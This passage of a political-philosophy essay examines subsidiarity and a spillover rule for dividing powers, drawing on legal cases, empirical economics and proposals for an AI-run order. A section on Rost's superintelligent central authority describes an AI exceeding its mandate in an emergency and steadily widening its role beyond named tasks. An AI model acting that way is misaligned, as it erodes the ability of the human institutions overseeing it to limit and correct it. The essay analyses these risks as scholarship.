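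A province and a city inside it might both have a strong claim to set language policy because each has its own culture. Self-determination can't settle which of them should set it. The spillover rule might, since it would give the power to the province if the city's policy had large effects on everyone around it.

The spillover rule, like any allocation rule, needs units to choose from, and South Africa under apartheid shows what can go wrong with them. People long defended the division of the country into "homelands" by appealing to a Calvinist doctrine, descended from the same sources as Althusius's, that each social circle is sovereign in its own affairs. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli object that the segregation was not voluntary, and that the system created the units it claimed to be giving power to. The homelands also held back their residents, although *subsidia* is meant to support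 people.

### Carbon prices in Canada

In 2021, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a federal law on pricing greenhouse gas emissions. Canadian courts let the federal government act on some matters of "national concern", and part of the test is whether the provinces are unable to deal with the matter themselves. Da Silva points out that everyone in the case agreed the provinces could set their own standards. Several had chosen not to. A year earlier, the Alberta Court of Appeal had used subsidiarity to argue against the law, but the Supreme Court did not address that argument directly.

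Greenhouse gases warm the whole planet, so the smallest unit that contains the effects of Alberta's emissions is the world, and the spillover rule favors neither Alberta nor Canada. Until some world body can decide, the closest way to follow the rule is to price emissions by the harm they do to everyone else. The rule gives as much reason to charge Canada that price as to charge Alberta.

If the only choice is between the provinces and the federal government, the efficiency claim favours the federal government, because a province that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the others.

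If the federal government bears the burden of proof, whether it met that burden depends on what "unable" means. It did if a province that predictably refuses to act counts as unable, but not if a province must lack the legal power or the means. Da Silva finds support for both readings in the judgment, and Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli had already raised the problem of provinces that can act but won't.

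The duty to help would require the federal government to offer money and expertise to any province that wanted to run its own scheme. It is less clear what the duty requires when a province wants no scheme.

Finally, if self-government is valuable in itself, then overriding Alberta is a loss even if the federal price is right. The constitution gives provinces power over their natural resources, so Alberta's objection had some constitutional basis. On Althusius's view, Alberta could have vetoed the law. On a milder view, the loss should be weighed against the benefit of lower emissions, and the federal government may still be right to act.

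### When the highest level is a company

Althusius, Pius XI and the drafters of the European treaties were mostly concerned with political authorities above the family and the town. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on artificial intelligence, Leo XIV applies subsidiarity to companies. He argues that in the digital world the highest level is "not the State, but rather major economic and technological actors". These companies hold the expertise and the data, and they set the conditions for using their services, the rules on what people see, and some of the terms on which people can earn a living.

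Leo gives no figures to support this, and it is doubtful as a point of law, since a government can still fine a platform or ban it from the country. But he is writing about de facto power over everyday life, where the claim is plausible. Elsewhere in the encyclical he observes that many of the private companies driving new technology have more resources than many governments.

Leo's account of the principle itself is traditional. He says higher authorities should protect and coordinate what individuals, families, local communities and the organizations in between do, without supplanting them. The state should intervene when necessary but not take over permanently. He also warns that subsidiarity without solidarity ends up protecting particular interests, so he would not support a rich town that cited subsidiarity to avoid paying for a poor one. Solidarity without subsidiarity, he adds, turns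 into welfare that does not foster responsibility.

The spillover rule fits companies badly because the people who run a platform are not a community that bears the effects of its decisions. Putting a global platform's decisions in the hands of everyone they affect would require something close to a world government. Leo proposes less. He wants independent checks on the companies, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and ways for people to seek redress, but he does not ask local communities to take over the platforms' systems. He wants states and transnational institutions to set rules that give schools, religious bodies and local communities a voice in decisions that affect daily life.

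If a company built and controlled the AI in an AI-run order, these demands would apply to the top tier directly. Leo also wants decisions made as close as possible to the people involved, so that nobody simply presents them with the result. This goes beyond the spillover rule. Suppose the AI correctly predicted that the people of Alder wanted a football pitch, and built it overnight. It would have respected their current preferences on a matter that affects nobody else, but they would have had no part in the decision.

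### Does subsidiarity pick out a unit?

Da Silva doubts that subsidiarity can determine who should hold which power. He asks for a principle that gives definite and acceptable answers, explains at least some of the ways real countries divide power, and keeps a presumption in favour of the closest level. He concludes that no version of subsidiarity does all of this.

One problem is that "closest" and "most affected" don't identify which unit should decide. Da Silva imagines a provincially owned park inside a city, used mostly by people from the suburbs. It is unclear who would be most affected if someone closed it to protect public health. City roads raise a similar problem, because commuters use them but pay no property tax to the city.

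If "closest" just means nearest, most powers should go to cities, or perhaps to neighbourhoods. One theory even gives boxing clubs a presumptive claim to decide. Yet most federations give cities no constitutional powers. Da Silva thinks that saying those federations are wrong leaves too much unexplained, since many of the existing arrangements seem perfectly acceptable.

The "most affected" test can also give a clear answer that few people would accept. Crime rates are higher in cities, which suggests that criminal law affects city-dwellers most, but hardly anyone thinks each city should therefore write its own criminal law.

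The deeper objection is that whenever subsidiarity gives a sensible answer, other principles already justify it. One common argument for local control is that local people know more. During an epidemic, a city might know best where to put testing sites this month, but that would not show that it should run public health in general, or even that it will still know best next year. Another argument is that strong local governments protect people against a tyrannical centre. That is a reason to give some local governments some powers, but it doesn't show which ones. Da Silva argues that we should appeal directly to knowledge or protection from tyranny when they support local control, and that a presumption in favour of local control leads to the wrong answer when they don't.

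The spillover rule handles the provincial park better than "closest" does. Closing the park affects people in both the city and the suburbs, so the decision belongs to the smallest body that includes them both. But this supports Da Silva's objection more than it answers it, because the answer comes from spillovers.

He also argues that subsidiarity often moves power up. The Canadian test, for example, lets the centre act whenever lower levels are unable to, so every finding that they are unable gives the centre more power. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli likewise report that the test has mostly helped to justify centralization. They cite the legal scholar Eugénie Brouillet, who notes that the European principle applies only where both levels already have power, while the Canadian test can bring a matter under federal control for the first time.

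Other Canadian cases do little to help the local side. In 2019, an argument based on subsidiarity failed to save local environmental standards that would have impeded a federal pipeline. In 2021, the Supreme Court allowed a province to change Toronto's electoral districts in the middle of an election. In the best-known Canadian case that mentions subsidiarity, the court upheld a town's ban on pesticides, but only because the ban fell within the terms of a valid provincial law.

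### Replies

One reply is that subsidiarity is useful even if it doesn't settle who gets which powers, because it makes people argue about the right things. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli think it can help keep a federation stable by giving people a way to challenge a division of powers and change it for stated reasons. Da Silva accepts that it might have such benefits but regards them as uncertain. They also depend on a continuing debate, which constitutions rarely get. He also accepts that appeals to subsidiarity have helped Indigenous communities in Canada that wanted their own rules on matrimonial property, though he thinks self-determination and individual rights would have justified those rules without it.

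Da Silva also objects that a presumption that is often overturned is barely a presumption. That doesn't seem to follow. Courts in many countries convict most defendants, yet the presumption of innocence still matters to those against whom the evidence is weak. A presumption in favour of Alder could matter in the same way. A higher government could still take over the parks when the spillover was plainly large, but the towns would keep them when nobody could tell how large it was.

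Follesdal concedes that subsidiarity helps only when people have already settled the ultimate objectives, and that it can't choose between legal orders with different ones. This is less of a problem when subsidiarity is combined with the spillover rule, which identifies a unit and specifies whose benefits and costs count. Subsidiarity is then needed only to decide what to do when estimates of those benefits and costs are poor, and how to treat a struggling unit.

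Da Silva finds the presumption more plausible for single decisions, such as whether to grant a licence, than for whole subjects, such as healthcare. A constitution has to divide power mostly by subject, because nobody could list every future decision. An AI might be able to allocate decisions one at a time, which would avoid some of his objections, but residents might then struggle to find out who was responsible for what.

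Da Silva (2025) later argues, in *Subsidiarity States and Intermediate Groups*, that subsidiarity does add something distinct in its older use, in relations between the state and bodies such as churches and universities. These bodies claim authority over a kind of activity, such as worship or scholarship, and the spillover rule doesn't take such claims into account. A university's choice of what to research can affect people all over the world, so the rule would assign that choice to the top tier. On the older understanding of subsidiarity, the university would have a claim to make the choice because research is its job.

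## What happened where governments divided powers by spillover?

Few governments have set out to divide powers by spillover. Most of the evidence comes from places where borders or responsibilities changed for other reasons, and economists then checked whether the results matched the theory.

### Sewage at the county line

Rivers are a good place to look for harm to neighbours because they flow one way. A town that releases sewage into a river just above its downstream border saves the cost of a sewer, and the next town gets the dirty water.

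The economist Hilary Sigman looked for free riding between countries in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001), using United Nations monitoring data to compare pollution in international rivers with pollution in rivers that stay inside one country. Her results suggested that free riding may add substantially to pollution in international rivers. But the estimates depended on whether she allowed for general differences between countries, so part of the gap may reflect which countries share rivers. In *Damming the Commons* (2015), Olmstead and Sigman found a similar pattern in major dams, which are more common some distance upstream of a foreign country. They also found some evidence that water treaties and multinational financing reduce this free riding.

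Comparisons of this kind have a weakness, because land near a border may differ from land elsewhere in ways that affect the water regardless of who governs it. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, avoided much of this problem by studying borders that moved. Brazil's counties kept splitting, from 4,492 in 1991 to 5,807 in 2005, so a monitoring station that had been far from any border might end up next to one while still on the same stretch of river.

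Their model explains what should happen next. Suppose people live evenly along a river, and pollution fades at a constant rate $\alpha$ as the water flows. An official whose county ends at point $b$ counts the harm from one unit of pollution released at point $x$ as

$$H(x) = \int_x^b e^{-\alpha(t-x)}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha(b-x)}}{\alpha}.$$

The official allows pollution up to the point where one more unit is worth only $H(x)$ to the polluter. At the exit border, $H$ is zero. If a county is one unit long, $\alpha = 1$, and a new border cuts the county in half, then $H$ falls from 0.53 to 0.22 for a household a quarter of the way down the original county's stretch of river. It falls because two thirds of the people harmed downstream now vote in another county, although the harm they suffer is the same.

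Lipscomb and Mobarak tested this at 372 pairs of neighbouring monitoring stations in all eight of Brazil's major river basins, using quarterly readings from 1990 to 2007. Borders moved at 191 of the pairs. They measured pollution by biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that bacteria use to break down organic matter in the water. The level is 2 milligrams per litre or less in clean water and 300 or more in raw sewage.

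Pollution rose by about 2.1% for every kilometre closer a station was to the point where the river left the county. The rise was steeper near the border, at 2.0% per kilometre one kilometre away and 1.4% ten kilometres away. Pollution seemed to stop rising past the border, although the evidence for this is weaker. Each extra border between two stations increased pollution by a little over 3%.

Counties don't split at random, and a growing district might both break away and pollute more. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore pretended that each split had happened earlier than it did. Pollution did not rise towards these sham borders. It did rise with the number of sham borders, by about 60% as much as with real ones, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When they compared only places that had split, the effect of each extra border grew to around 5%, but the effect of distance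 was no longer statistically significant. The first check therefore leaves some doubt about the effect of extra borders, and the second about the effect of distance.

In another check, pollutants that come mainly from soil erosion, which county officials can't easily control, showed no systematic pattern around borders. Satellite images of lights at night showed settlements growing slightly faster along the stretch of river that became the downstream end of a county after a split. Local water managers told Lipscomb and Mobarak that counties let people build there without proper sewers.

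Splitting a county raised pollution moderately, by about 9% at a typical station. That was enough to bring average water almost to the level at which the United States considers it unfit for recreation. Pollution rose even though the new counties spent more per person on capital projects.

Brazil later encouraged committees in which the counties along a river negotiate, much like the joint parks board for Alder and Birch. Where a committee operated, pollution rose by only about 0.3% per kilometre towards the border, which is statistically indistinguishable from no rise. But this estimate rests on 339 readings from 23 stations, and Lipscomb and Mobarak call it suggestive. They also report that the rise disappears when neighbouring mayors belong to the same party, but their printed coefficients imply that a shared party makes almost no difference.

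None of these borders were drawn to match counties to the area their decisions affect. *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026) attributes the surge in new municipalities between 1988 and 1996 to generous federal subsidies and lenient rules. Congress then stopped the surge with a constitutional amendment that centralized approval and required evidence that a new municipality could pay its way. The amendment dealt with the cost to the treasury but did nothing for the people downstream.

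Similar harm appears in the United States, where states can take over the enforcement of federal environmental rules. Lipscomb and Mobarak cite a 2005 study by Sigman, which found that water quality was 4% worse downstream of states that had done so, at a cost of about $17 million a year. However, *Endogenous Decentralization in Federal Environmental Policies* (Chang, Sigman and Traub, 2014) found that, in two federal programmes, states with a stronger preference for environmental protection took over sooner, which suggests that they wanted stricter rules. The findings are compatible if a state can be strict about pollution that reaches its own voters and careless about pollution that flows into other states.

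### Liquor and literacy

Under Oates's theorem, local provision has an advantage when places want different things. If legislators think the same way, they should leave more decisions to localities where people disagree more. In *Endogenous Policy Decentralization* (2002), Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee present what they describe as the first formal test of this idea. They studied liquor control in the United States from 1934 to 1970, after national Prohibition ended, when a state could set one policy for everybody or leave the matter to its localities. They found that states with more varied preferences were more likely to leave it to the localities.

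This supports the theory as a description of what states do. It is weaker evidence that anyone benefited, because a legislature that only wanted to avoid a quarrel between religious opponents of alcohol and brewers would have done the same. Liquor also has spillovers, since a resident of a dry county can drive to a wet one and back.

In 1994, Bolivia's government moved substantial funds from central agencies to the municipalities. In *Does decentralization increase government responsiveness to local needs?*, Faguet (2004) found that public investment then shifted towards education and social services, and that the shift followed objective measures of need. For example, investment in education rose where more people were illiterate. The smallest and poorest municipalities drove the national change by spending the money on their most urgent projects. This is evidence against the common view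 that poor local governments are too weak or corrupt to be trusted with money.

Faguet later extended the test to every Bolivian municipality from 1987 to 2007. *Decentralization & Responsiveness Across Bolivia* reports large changes in education, health, water management and agriculture, and smaller ones in transport and sanitation. He found some municipalities accountable and efficient, and others systematically corrupt. *Decentralisation's Effects on Public Investment* (Faguet 2007) reports that investment in Colombia also moved from infrastructure to social services.

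The Bolivian reform covered the whole country at once, so other changes of the 1990s could explain part of the shift in spending. But those changes would have had to favour schools in the least literate places, which seems unlikely. The reform also increased municipalities' budgets along with their freedom, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A Norwegian reform that Agrawal and colleagues describe kept municipal grants fixed but relaxed the rules on how to divide them among services. Spending on each service then began to follow local demand.

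Faguet's measures mostly capture what communities need, which can differ from what their residents prefer. A village with high illiteracy needs a school even if its residents would rather have a football pitch. The Bolivian result therefore shows that local control moved money towards what an informed outsider might have recommended, but it is only indirect evidence that people got what they wanted at the time. The Norwegian study comes closer to showing this, because it compares spending with local characteristics that predict demand.

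### Voting with one's feet

Local control brings little benefit if every town contains the same mix of people. In the Alder and Birch example with logarithmic benefits and no spillovers, if half the people in each town have a valuation of 3 and half have a valuation of 1, each council builds two acres. Total welfare is −1.227, the same as under uniform central provision. If the people in Birch with a valuation of 3 swap houses with the people in Alder with a valuation of 1, Alder builds three acres, Birch builds one, and welfare rises to −0.704. All of the gain from local choice in the original example therefore depended on people with similar tastes already living together.

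In 1956, Tiebout argued that people would make such moves voluntarily. Households willing to pay high taxes for good schools would move to towns that had both, and those that wanted neither would go elsewhere. Their choice of town would show what they want from government, much as their purchases show what they want from shops.

The model needs strong assumptions. Households can move freely and know what every town offers. There are many towns to choose from, and nobody has to live near a job, because everybody lives on dividends. Nothing spills over between towns. Each town tries to reach and keep the size at which its services cost least per resident.

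Later theorists found that free movement alone doesn't lead to the efficient outcome. Agrawal and colleagues describe models in which residents vote on spending and move as they please, yet end up in mixed towns of the wrong size. The outcome is efficient if competing developers build whole communities and charge an entry fee for a given level of service. Some fast-growing parts of American cities look a little like this, but Agrawal and colleagues consider the developer model generally unrealistic and useful mainly as a benchmark.

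If people do sort themselves in this way, cheaper travel and easier moving should make towns more different over time, or at least not more alike. Rhode and Strumpf (2003), in *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, tested this with data on all US counties from 1850 to 1990, and on a sample of municipalities and every municipality in the Boston area from 1870 to 1990. Moving became much cheaper over that time, but communities grew more alike. They found that counties converged in school spending and taxes, and in residents' age, education, income, race, religion, home ownership and votes. They conclude that forces working against sorting have dominated people's decisions about where to live.

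One explanation, from Agrawal and colleagues, is that employers need different kinds of workers, who have to live within reach of the same jobs. Another possibility is that Americans' circumstances and tastes converged across the country, so that places grew alike even while people went on sorting. Whatever the cause, the finding weakens the argument from sorting, because towns that want the same things gain less from deciding separately.

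Studies of a single period give Tiebout more support. *Estimating Equilibrium Models of Local Jurisdictions* (Epple and Sieg, 1998) derives how households of different incomes would be spread across communities, and how housing prices would vary, if nobody could do better by moving. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the data satisfied these conditions. A follow-up on the Boston area, *Interjurisdictional Sorting and Majority Rule* (Epple, Romer and Sieg, 2001), tests whether local spending was also what a majority of residents would vote for. It rejects models with myopic voters, who ignore how their vote affects who moves in and what houses cost.

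The Boston findings on the two sides of this dispute don't contradict each other, because households can be sorted by income across the suburbs in any given year while the suburbs become more alike over a century. The Epple and Sieg result is also compatible with people choosing a town for its houses or neighbours and accepting whatever parks it has.

Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, predicted that when a neighbourhood's air becomes cleaner for reasons outside its control, its population should grow, and that after a large improvement its residents should be richer relative to those elsewhere. Earlier tests had often used whole counties or census tracts, which can hide short moves. Banzhaf and Walsh used much smaller Californian neighbourhoods, built from half-mile circles, according to a blog post on the study (Economic Logic, *Voting with your feet*, 2008).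 They found strong support for the idea that households vote with their feet.

Their study tests only half of Tiebout's model, because the neighbourhoods didn't choose their air. It shows that people move towards something they value, but not that local governments offer different packages. If incomes rise because richer people move in after the air improves, some of the benefit goes to newcomers and landlords rather than to the people who had breathed the dirty air.

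Gramlich and Rubinfeld asked Michigan households how much public spending they wanted and compared the answers with what they got. Within metropolitan areas, where there were many communities to choose from, people in the same community wanted fairly similar amounts, and actual spending came close to what they wanted. The match was worse in rural areas, where there was little choice. These results fit Tiebout's requirement that there be many towns within reach.

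People may also care more about who their neighbours are than about what the council does. Bayer and McMillan (2011), in *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification*, used estimates of what households value to simulate a fall in commuting costs. In the simulation, segregation rose markedly by race and education, and less by income. Easier movement could therefore produce sorting that Tiebout's argument gives no reason to welcome. The historical convergence that Rhode and Strumpf found suggests that other forces can outweigh this sorting.

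Baicker, Clemens and Singhal call the evidence for the model's main predictions mixed, and that seems right. People move for local conditions, especially within a metropolitan area, but there is little sign that movement alone has divided a country into communities with distinct tastes.

### Do federations follow the rule?

In *What does the European Union do?*, Alesina, Angeloni and Schuknecht (2005) measured how much policy the Union's institutions made in each field over about 30 years, and compared the result with what economic models recommend and what European citizens said they wanted. They found that the Union's activity had grown sharply, but at very different speeds in different fields. Some fields that would normally belong at the Union level had stayed with the member states, and the overall division was partly inconsistent with the economic criteria.

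Defence has large spillovers, because an army that deters an invader also protects the countries behind it, yet governments guard control of their armies closely. Part of the mismatch between spillovers and the actual division of powers could arise because citizens value national control, which the spillover rule leaves out unless somebody counts it as a preference. But Alesina and colleagues measured the European Union's powers two decades ago, and those powers have since changed.

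American welfare policy moved away from one of the theory's remedies. If a state that is generous to poor people attracts more of them from other states, it has a reason to be less generous than its residents would like. Most studies from before the welfare reform of the 1990s found that some people moved for higher benefits. Matching grants correct this problem, and the federal government used to pay them at rates that differed between states, though Agrawal and colleagues doubt that it paid them for this reason. The reform replaced the matching grants with fixed sums, which was a step backwards by the same analysis.

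Agrawal and colleagues also note that countries have kept decentralizing while climate change has strengthened the case for larger units. Between 2000 and 2019, the share of tax revenue that went to governments below the national level rose from 40% to 47% in the United States. This is consistent with the rule, since a country could hand its schools to the regions and its carbon price to a world body. But governments have found it much easier to give powers to existing smaller bodies than to create larger ones.

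### From ministries to an AI

The river findings should carry over to an AI-run order better than the others. They depend on communities looking after their own members and on rivers carrying pollution downstream, and both would remain true in an order that protected current preferences. Giving Fred's town the final say over its sewers would encourage the behaviour that Lipscomb and Mobarak found, however wise the top tier was. Their results don't show how well a charge or a matching grant from an AI would work, because the counties they studied faced neither.

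The Bolivian and Norwegian findings apply less well to an AI-run order, because the alternative to local control in both countries was a human ministry with limited knowledge and its own political interests. Faguet's municipalities may have done better than the central agencies just because they knew which villages lacked schools, and an AI might know that too. The findings are more useful as evidence against the fear that ordinary people will waste money and authority if given them. In Bolivia they mostly didn't, and much of the improvement came from the poorest places.

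The evidence on sorting suggests caution about an order that relies on people leaving communities they dislike. Even in American cities, with many suburbs to choose from, moving has matched people with policies imperfectly. An AI could make moving cheaper and give people better information about each place, but nobody has data on how people would sort themselves under those conditions.

All these studies also judge local decisions by standards, such as clean water and literate children, that probably fit both people's current preferences and their idealized values. A protected domain matters most when the two conflict, as they do over Alder's football pitch and the AI's wildflowers. No federation has had a central authority that knew what its citizens would want on reflection and had to decide whether to let them choose something else.

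## Which decisions would each level hold in an AI-run order?

Nobody has built an order in which a very capable AI leaves most decisions to the communities under it. But several writers have proposed similar designs, with many different communities under one central authority that does very little. They differ mainly on which tasks they think the centre must do.

### Nozick's framework

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended the minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does almost nothing else. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he describes a fantasy in which anyone can create a world, including its people, by imagining it. Everyone in the new world can do the same and leave for a world of their own. A world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. Nobody could remain an absolute monarch, because his subjects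 would all leave for an identical world without him.

Real people can't do this, so Nozick settles for what he calls a framework for utopias. People form communities voluntarily, each with its own idea of the good life, and no community may impose its idea on another. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha, the baseball manager Casey Stengel and a few dozen others, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Even if one could, he doubts anyone could work out what it was by sitting down to design it. Letting people try many communities and abandon the bad ones takes less knowledge.

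The central authority in this framework has three main jobs. It stops communities from invading each other, settles disputes they can't settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. Nozick admits the third job is messy, since someone might want to leave after his community has paid for his education on the understanding that he would work there, or just before it punishes him for a crime. He also leaves open how people would limit the central authority to these jobs, because he has nothing to add to the usual literature on checks and balances.

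The right to leave a community is of little use to someone no other community will accept. In Nozick's model, a community admits a newcomer only if it gains at least as much as it gives up, and competition between communities means that each person receives exactly what they contribute. Someone who needs nursing day and night would be free to leave any community but might not find another that would take them.

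People may stay in a community without being content there. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, notes that moving is costly in the real world, so a community can be stable without being anybody's favourite. If Fred would be better off by 8 in Birch but moving would cost him 10, he stays in Alder. Bader treats stability as a sign of a good community only if moving costs nothing and nobody is forcing people to stay.

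Bader also shows that the framework could in principle let everyone live in the kind of community they want, but couldn't satisfy someone who wants the whole world to share his religion unless everyone did. He thinks it is reasonable to ignore such preferences because, unlike preferences about one's own community, they can't all be satisfied at once. The spillover rule needs something like this argument. Without it, Birch could claim a say in how Alder's residents dress on the ground that the sight of them, or even the thought of them, was upsetting.

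Nozick says that his framework is the minimal state. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies this. Bader observes that many states larger than the minimal one also leave room for experiments in living.

### Archipelago and its critics

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the centre more to do. His *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) starts from a difficulty with Mill's harm principle. If only violence and theft count as harm, the government can't restrict cigarette advertising. But if indirect harms count too, almost anything can qualify, and people argue endlessly about whether gay marriage or home schooling damages society.

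Alexander proposes letting people who agree about indirect harms live together. He imagines a wizard who reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to support itself. Conservative Christians start a community with only wholesome films, and dieters start one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff room. People move until the indirect harms, or spillovers, fall mostly on those who signed up to the same rules.

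A united government, UniGov, has a surprisingly long list of duties for a body that Alexander says does very little:

- It runs an army, which the communities pay for, to stop any of them from invading another.
- It stops communities from doing serious harm to others, for example by emitting carbon.
- It prevents communities from broadcasting media to places that don't want them.
- It gives free passage to anyone who wants to leave, and punishes any community that tries to stop them.
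- It regulates child-rearing and teaches every child about the other communities.
- It runs a capital city that must admit everybody.
- It taxes people who enjoy the services of a high-tax community and then leave to avoid paying for them.

The 2026 essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes UniGov as guarding only the right to leave. An institution limited to that role would be much smaller, and it would not work, because leaving doesn't help islanders if the island they move to will also flood.

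Alexander himself objects that there is no empty archipelago, and that people rarely move for political reasons even when they can. Americans have fifty states to choose from and seldom choose one for its policies. Rhode and Strumpf found that American communities grew more alike over a long period, which gives the second objection some support.

Critics have also objected to UniGov itself. It has the only serious army, taxes everyone and writes the one compulsory lesson. Unhappy islanders can leave their island, but they can't leave UniGov. Alexander doesn't say who would run UniGov or whether the islanders would have a vote. On this view, UniGov makes the important decisions and leaves the details to the islands.

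The best reply is that Archipelago is a way to judge which direction to move in. Alexander says it isn't a practical solution, and his recommendations are modest. He thinks a Canadian province should let a conservative Christian law school open, and that people should be able to form subcultures, especially online, without others trying to stop them.

That is a fair defence of the essay, but it doesn't help someone planning an AI-run order, because the AI might be able to do much of what the wizard does. If it could make moving cheap and build new places to live, the objections about land and reluctant movers would be much weaker. But the objection about UniGov would be stronger, because the islanders could neither overpower nor outthink the centre.

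### Giving the centre to a superintelligence

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines an AI that far surpasses any human institution across most of what governments do, and gives it a fixed role in a system with several levels. Its authority covers a named task, such as resolving coordination failures, watching for threats to human existence or checking that countries comply with a treaty. National, regional and local governments keep everything else. Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve the AI, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it.

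Rost tests this arrangement, without recommending it, against six requirements people usually place on powerful unelected bodies such as central banks. He finds that it fails four of them because of the gap in ability, even if the AI is honestly trying to do its job. He thinks better institutions might repair two of the failures: the AI's tendency to take on more and more decisions, and the danger of depending on a single system.

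He describes three ways in which the centre's role could grow. Local legislatures might see how well the AI handles its first task and lawfully hand it others, one at a time. In an emergency, the AI might exceed its mandate so successfully that people approve its actions afterwards. And since policy areas overlap, an AI that is good at finding connections would always have a reason to extend its role.

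Subsidiarity leaves a decision with a lower level if that level can handle it adequately. That test becomes easier to fail as the AI improves, until the AI may be able to run everything better than anyone else. The spillover rule protects local decisions better because it doesn't depend on who is more competent. Even if the AI could plan Alder's flower beds perfectly, they would still affect only Alder, so Alder would keep the decision. It could ask the AI for advice, or let it do the planting, and keep the right to change its mind.

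The rule protects much less against the third danger, because a connection between two policy areas may well be a spillover. Rost's list of named tasks is safer, since the AI can't add to it by discovering new connections. But a list made today would leave out problems nobody has thought of yet. A compromise would be to draw up the list using the spillover rule and require people's consent, at regular intervals, to any additions.

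That consent would have to be binding, because Alder would have little protection if the top tier could hear objections and proceed anyway. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law belongs at a lower level, and if enough of them do so within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal. Rost recounts the first such review, in 2012, after twelve parliaments opposed a proposed regulation on the right to collective action, which includes strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of support from governments, but it was legally free to proceed.

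*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* gives a different reason for keeping the centre small. Nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and dangerous AI may all need global bodies, and each works better with a single job. The essay's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency. If activists used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, its inspectors would lose their credibility there, and Iran would get nuclear weapons without becoming feminist.

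This is persuasive for an agency that depends on countries letting it in, but a superintelligent top tier might not need anyone's cooperation. The case for keeping its powers narrow would then depend on the need to protect people from it, which the example doesn't address. The essay also says that anyone who wants a new global treaty of this kind should be willing to abolish another central agency, such as the one that runs American state pensions. That doesn't follow, because paying pensions doesn't interfere with inspecting reactors.

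### A few levels or many overlapping bodies

In Rost's summary, the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks distinguish two ways of dividing power between levels. The first has a few levels of general-purpose government, such as town, province and country, and each handles many subjects. The second has many bodies with one task each, whose territories overlap and which people can create or dissolve as needed. Rost thinks a limited AI authority most closely resembles the second kind, an example of which is an American water district.

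The spillover rule also leads to the second kind, as Musgrave's point about overlapping jurisdictions implied. AI could do much of the work of staffing so many bodies, but Fred would still have to follow four or five of them instead of one to hold them to account.

In the 1990s, the economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed a more radical version, which they called functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions. Each body performs one function over whatever area suits that function, and it can raise its own taxes. Members vote on what the body does and can leave it for a rival.

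This partly solves the problem of people who don't want to move. Fred could transfer his children from Alder's school association to another one without giving up his house, his job or his friends. Alexander's online subcultures work in the same way. But this helps only with services that providers can limit to members. Fred and his neighbour can't have different noise rules, because they both hear the same drums.

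Letting towns leave also doesn't work where the body exists to control a spillover. Suppose Alder would save 60 by discharging raw sewage into the river, and the sewage would do 90 of harm to Birch. If Alder could leave the river authority, it would, and the two towns together would be 30 worse off. Membership of the river authority therefore has to be compulsory, while membership of the school association can be voluntary, at least if towns that leave don't leave the others paying for a half-empty building.

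Some proposals for governing AI divide power by expertise instead. Under one quoted in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, professional bodies, academic institutions and open-source communities would govern the use of AI in their own fields. States would handle only a few larger problems, such as the security of the most advanced models and limits on dangerous capabilities. One advantage is that most of these bodies already exist. But although a doctors' association understands medicine, patients bear the consequences of its decisions, and the spillover rule would give them a vote. Even according to the quoted passage, no arrangement of such bodies can fix the concentration of AI development in a handful of companies.

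### Eight decisions

The table applies the spillover rule to eight decisions, from one that barely affects anyone outside a household to some that affect everybody. Digital minds here are computer programs that might have experiences of their own.

| Decision | Whom it affects | Who would decide | How clear is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a household eats | The household, and others slightly through farm emissions | The household, at prices that include the emissions | Clear |
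| Town noise rules | People within earshot | The street or the town, or a joint board near a border | Mostly clear |
| Discharge into a shared river | Everyone downstream | An authority that includes every town on the river | Clear about the unit, less clear about the limit |
| Schooling | Children and parents first, then future neighbours and employers | Parents or a school association, above a minimum that a higher level sets | Unclear |
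| Pathogen research | Almost nobody, or the whole world, depending on the germ | The laboratory's own community for harmless germs, the top tier for those that could spread | Clear at the extremes |
| Creating digital minds | The new minds, and possibly everyone | The top tier by default, because no smaller unit contains all those affected | Very unclear |
| Training powerful AI | Potentially everyone | The top tier | Clear about the level, but awkward if the top tier is itself an AI |
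| Claims on unowned resources | Everyone who might have used them | The top tier sets the terms, and units use what they receive | Clear about the level, unclear about the shares |

The diet row is clear only as long as nobody creates a spillover by accident. Suppose Alder has a common health fund, and Fred's sausages raise its expected costs. The fund has now given his neighbours a stake in what he eats. If that were enough to give them a vote, any town with a generous health service could regulate everything its residents ate, drank or did at weekends. It would be better for the town to decide the fund's terms, including whether to charge Fred a bit more, which many people would dislike, and for Fred to decide what he eats.

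Giving a decision to the right unit doesn't settle disputes inside that unit. For example, a ban on drumming after ten o'clock helps people who want to sleep and hurts drummers. If both groups live on the same street, all the effects fall there. The street can then decide by its usual procedure, whatever the AI believes about the benefits of music, though the drummers may lose every vote.

For the river, the authority should set a limit on pollution and leave each town to choose how to meet it. One town might build a treatment plant, and another might move its dairy. The authority needs to know what enters the river, but not how each town keeps the rest out.

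A claim to an unowned resource, such as an uninhabited island, the deep seabed or material in space, has a spillover even if it pollutes nothing, because it prevents everyone else from claiming that resource. Letting the first arrival keep the resource is also wasteful. If ten towns have an equal chance of winning an island worth 100, each might spend up to 10 on faster ships, and together they could spend everything the island is worth.

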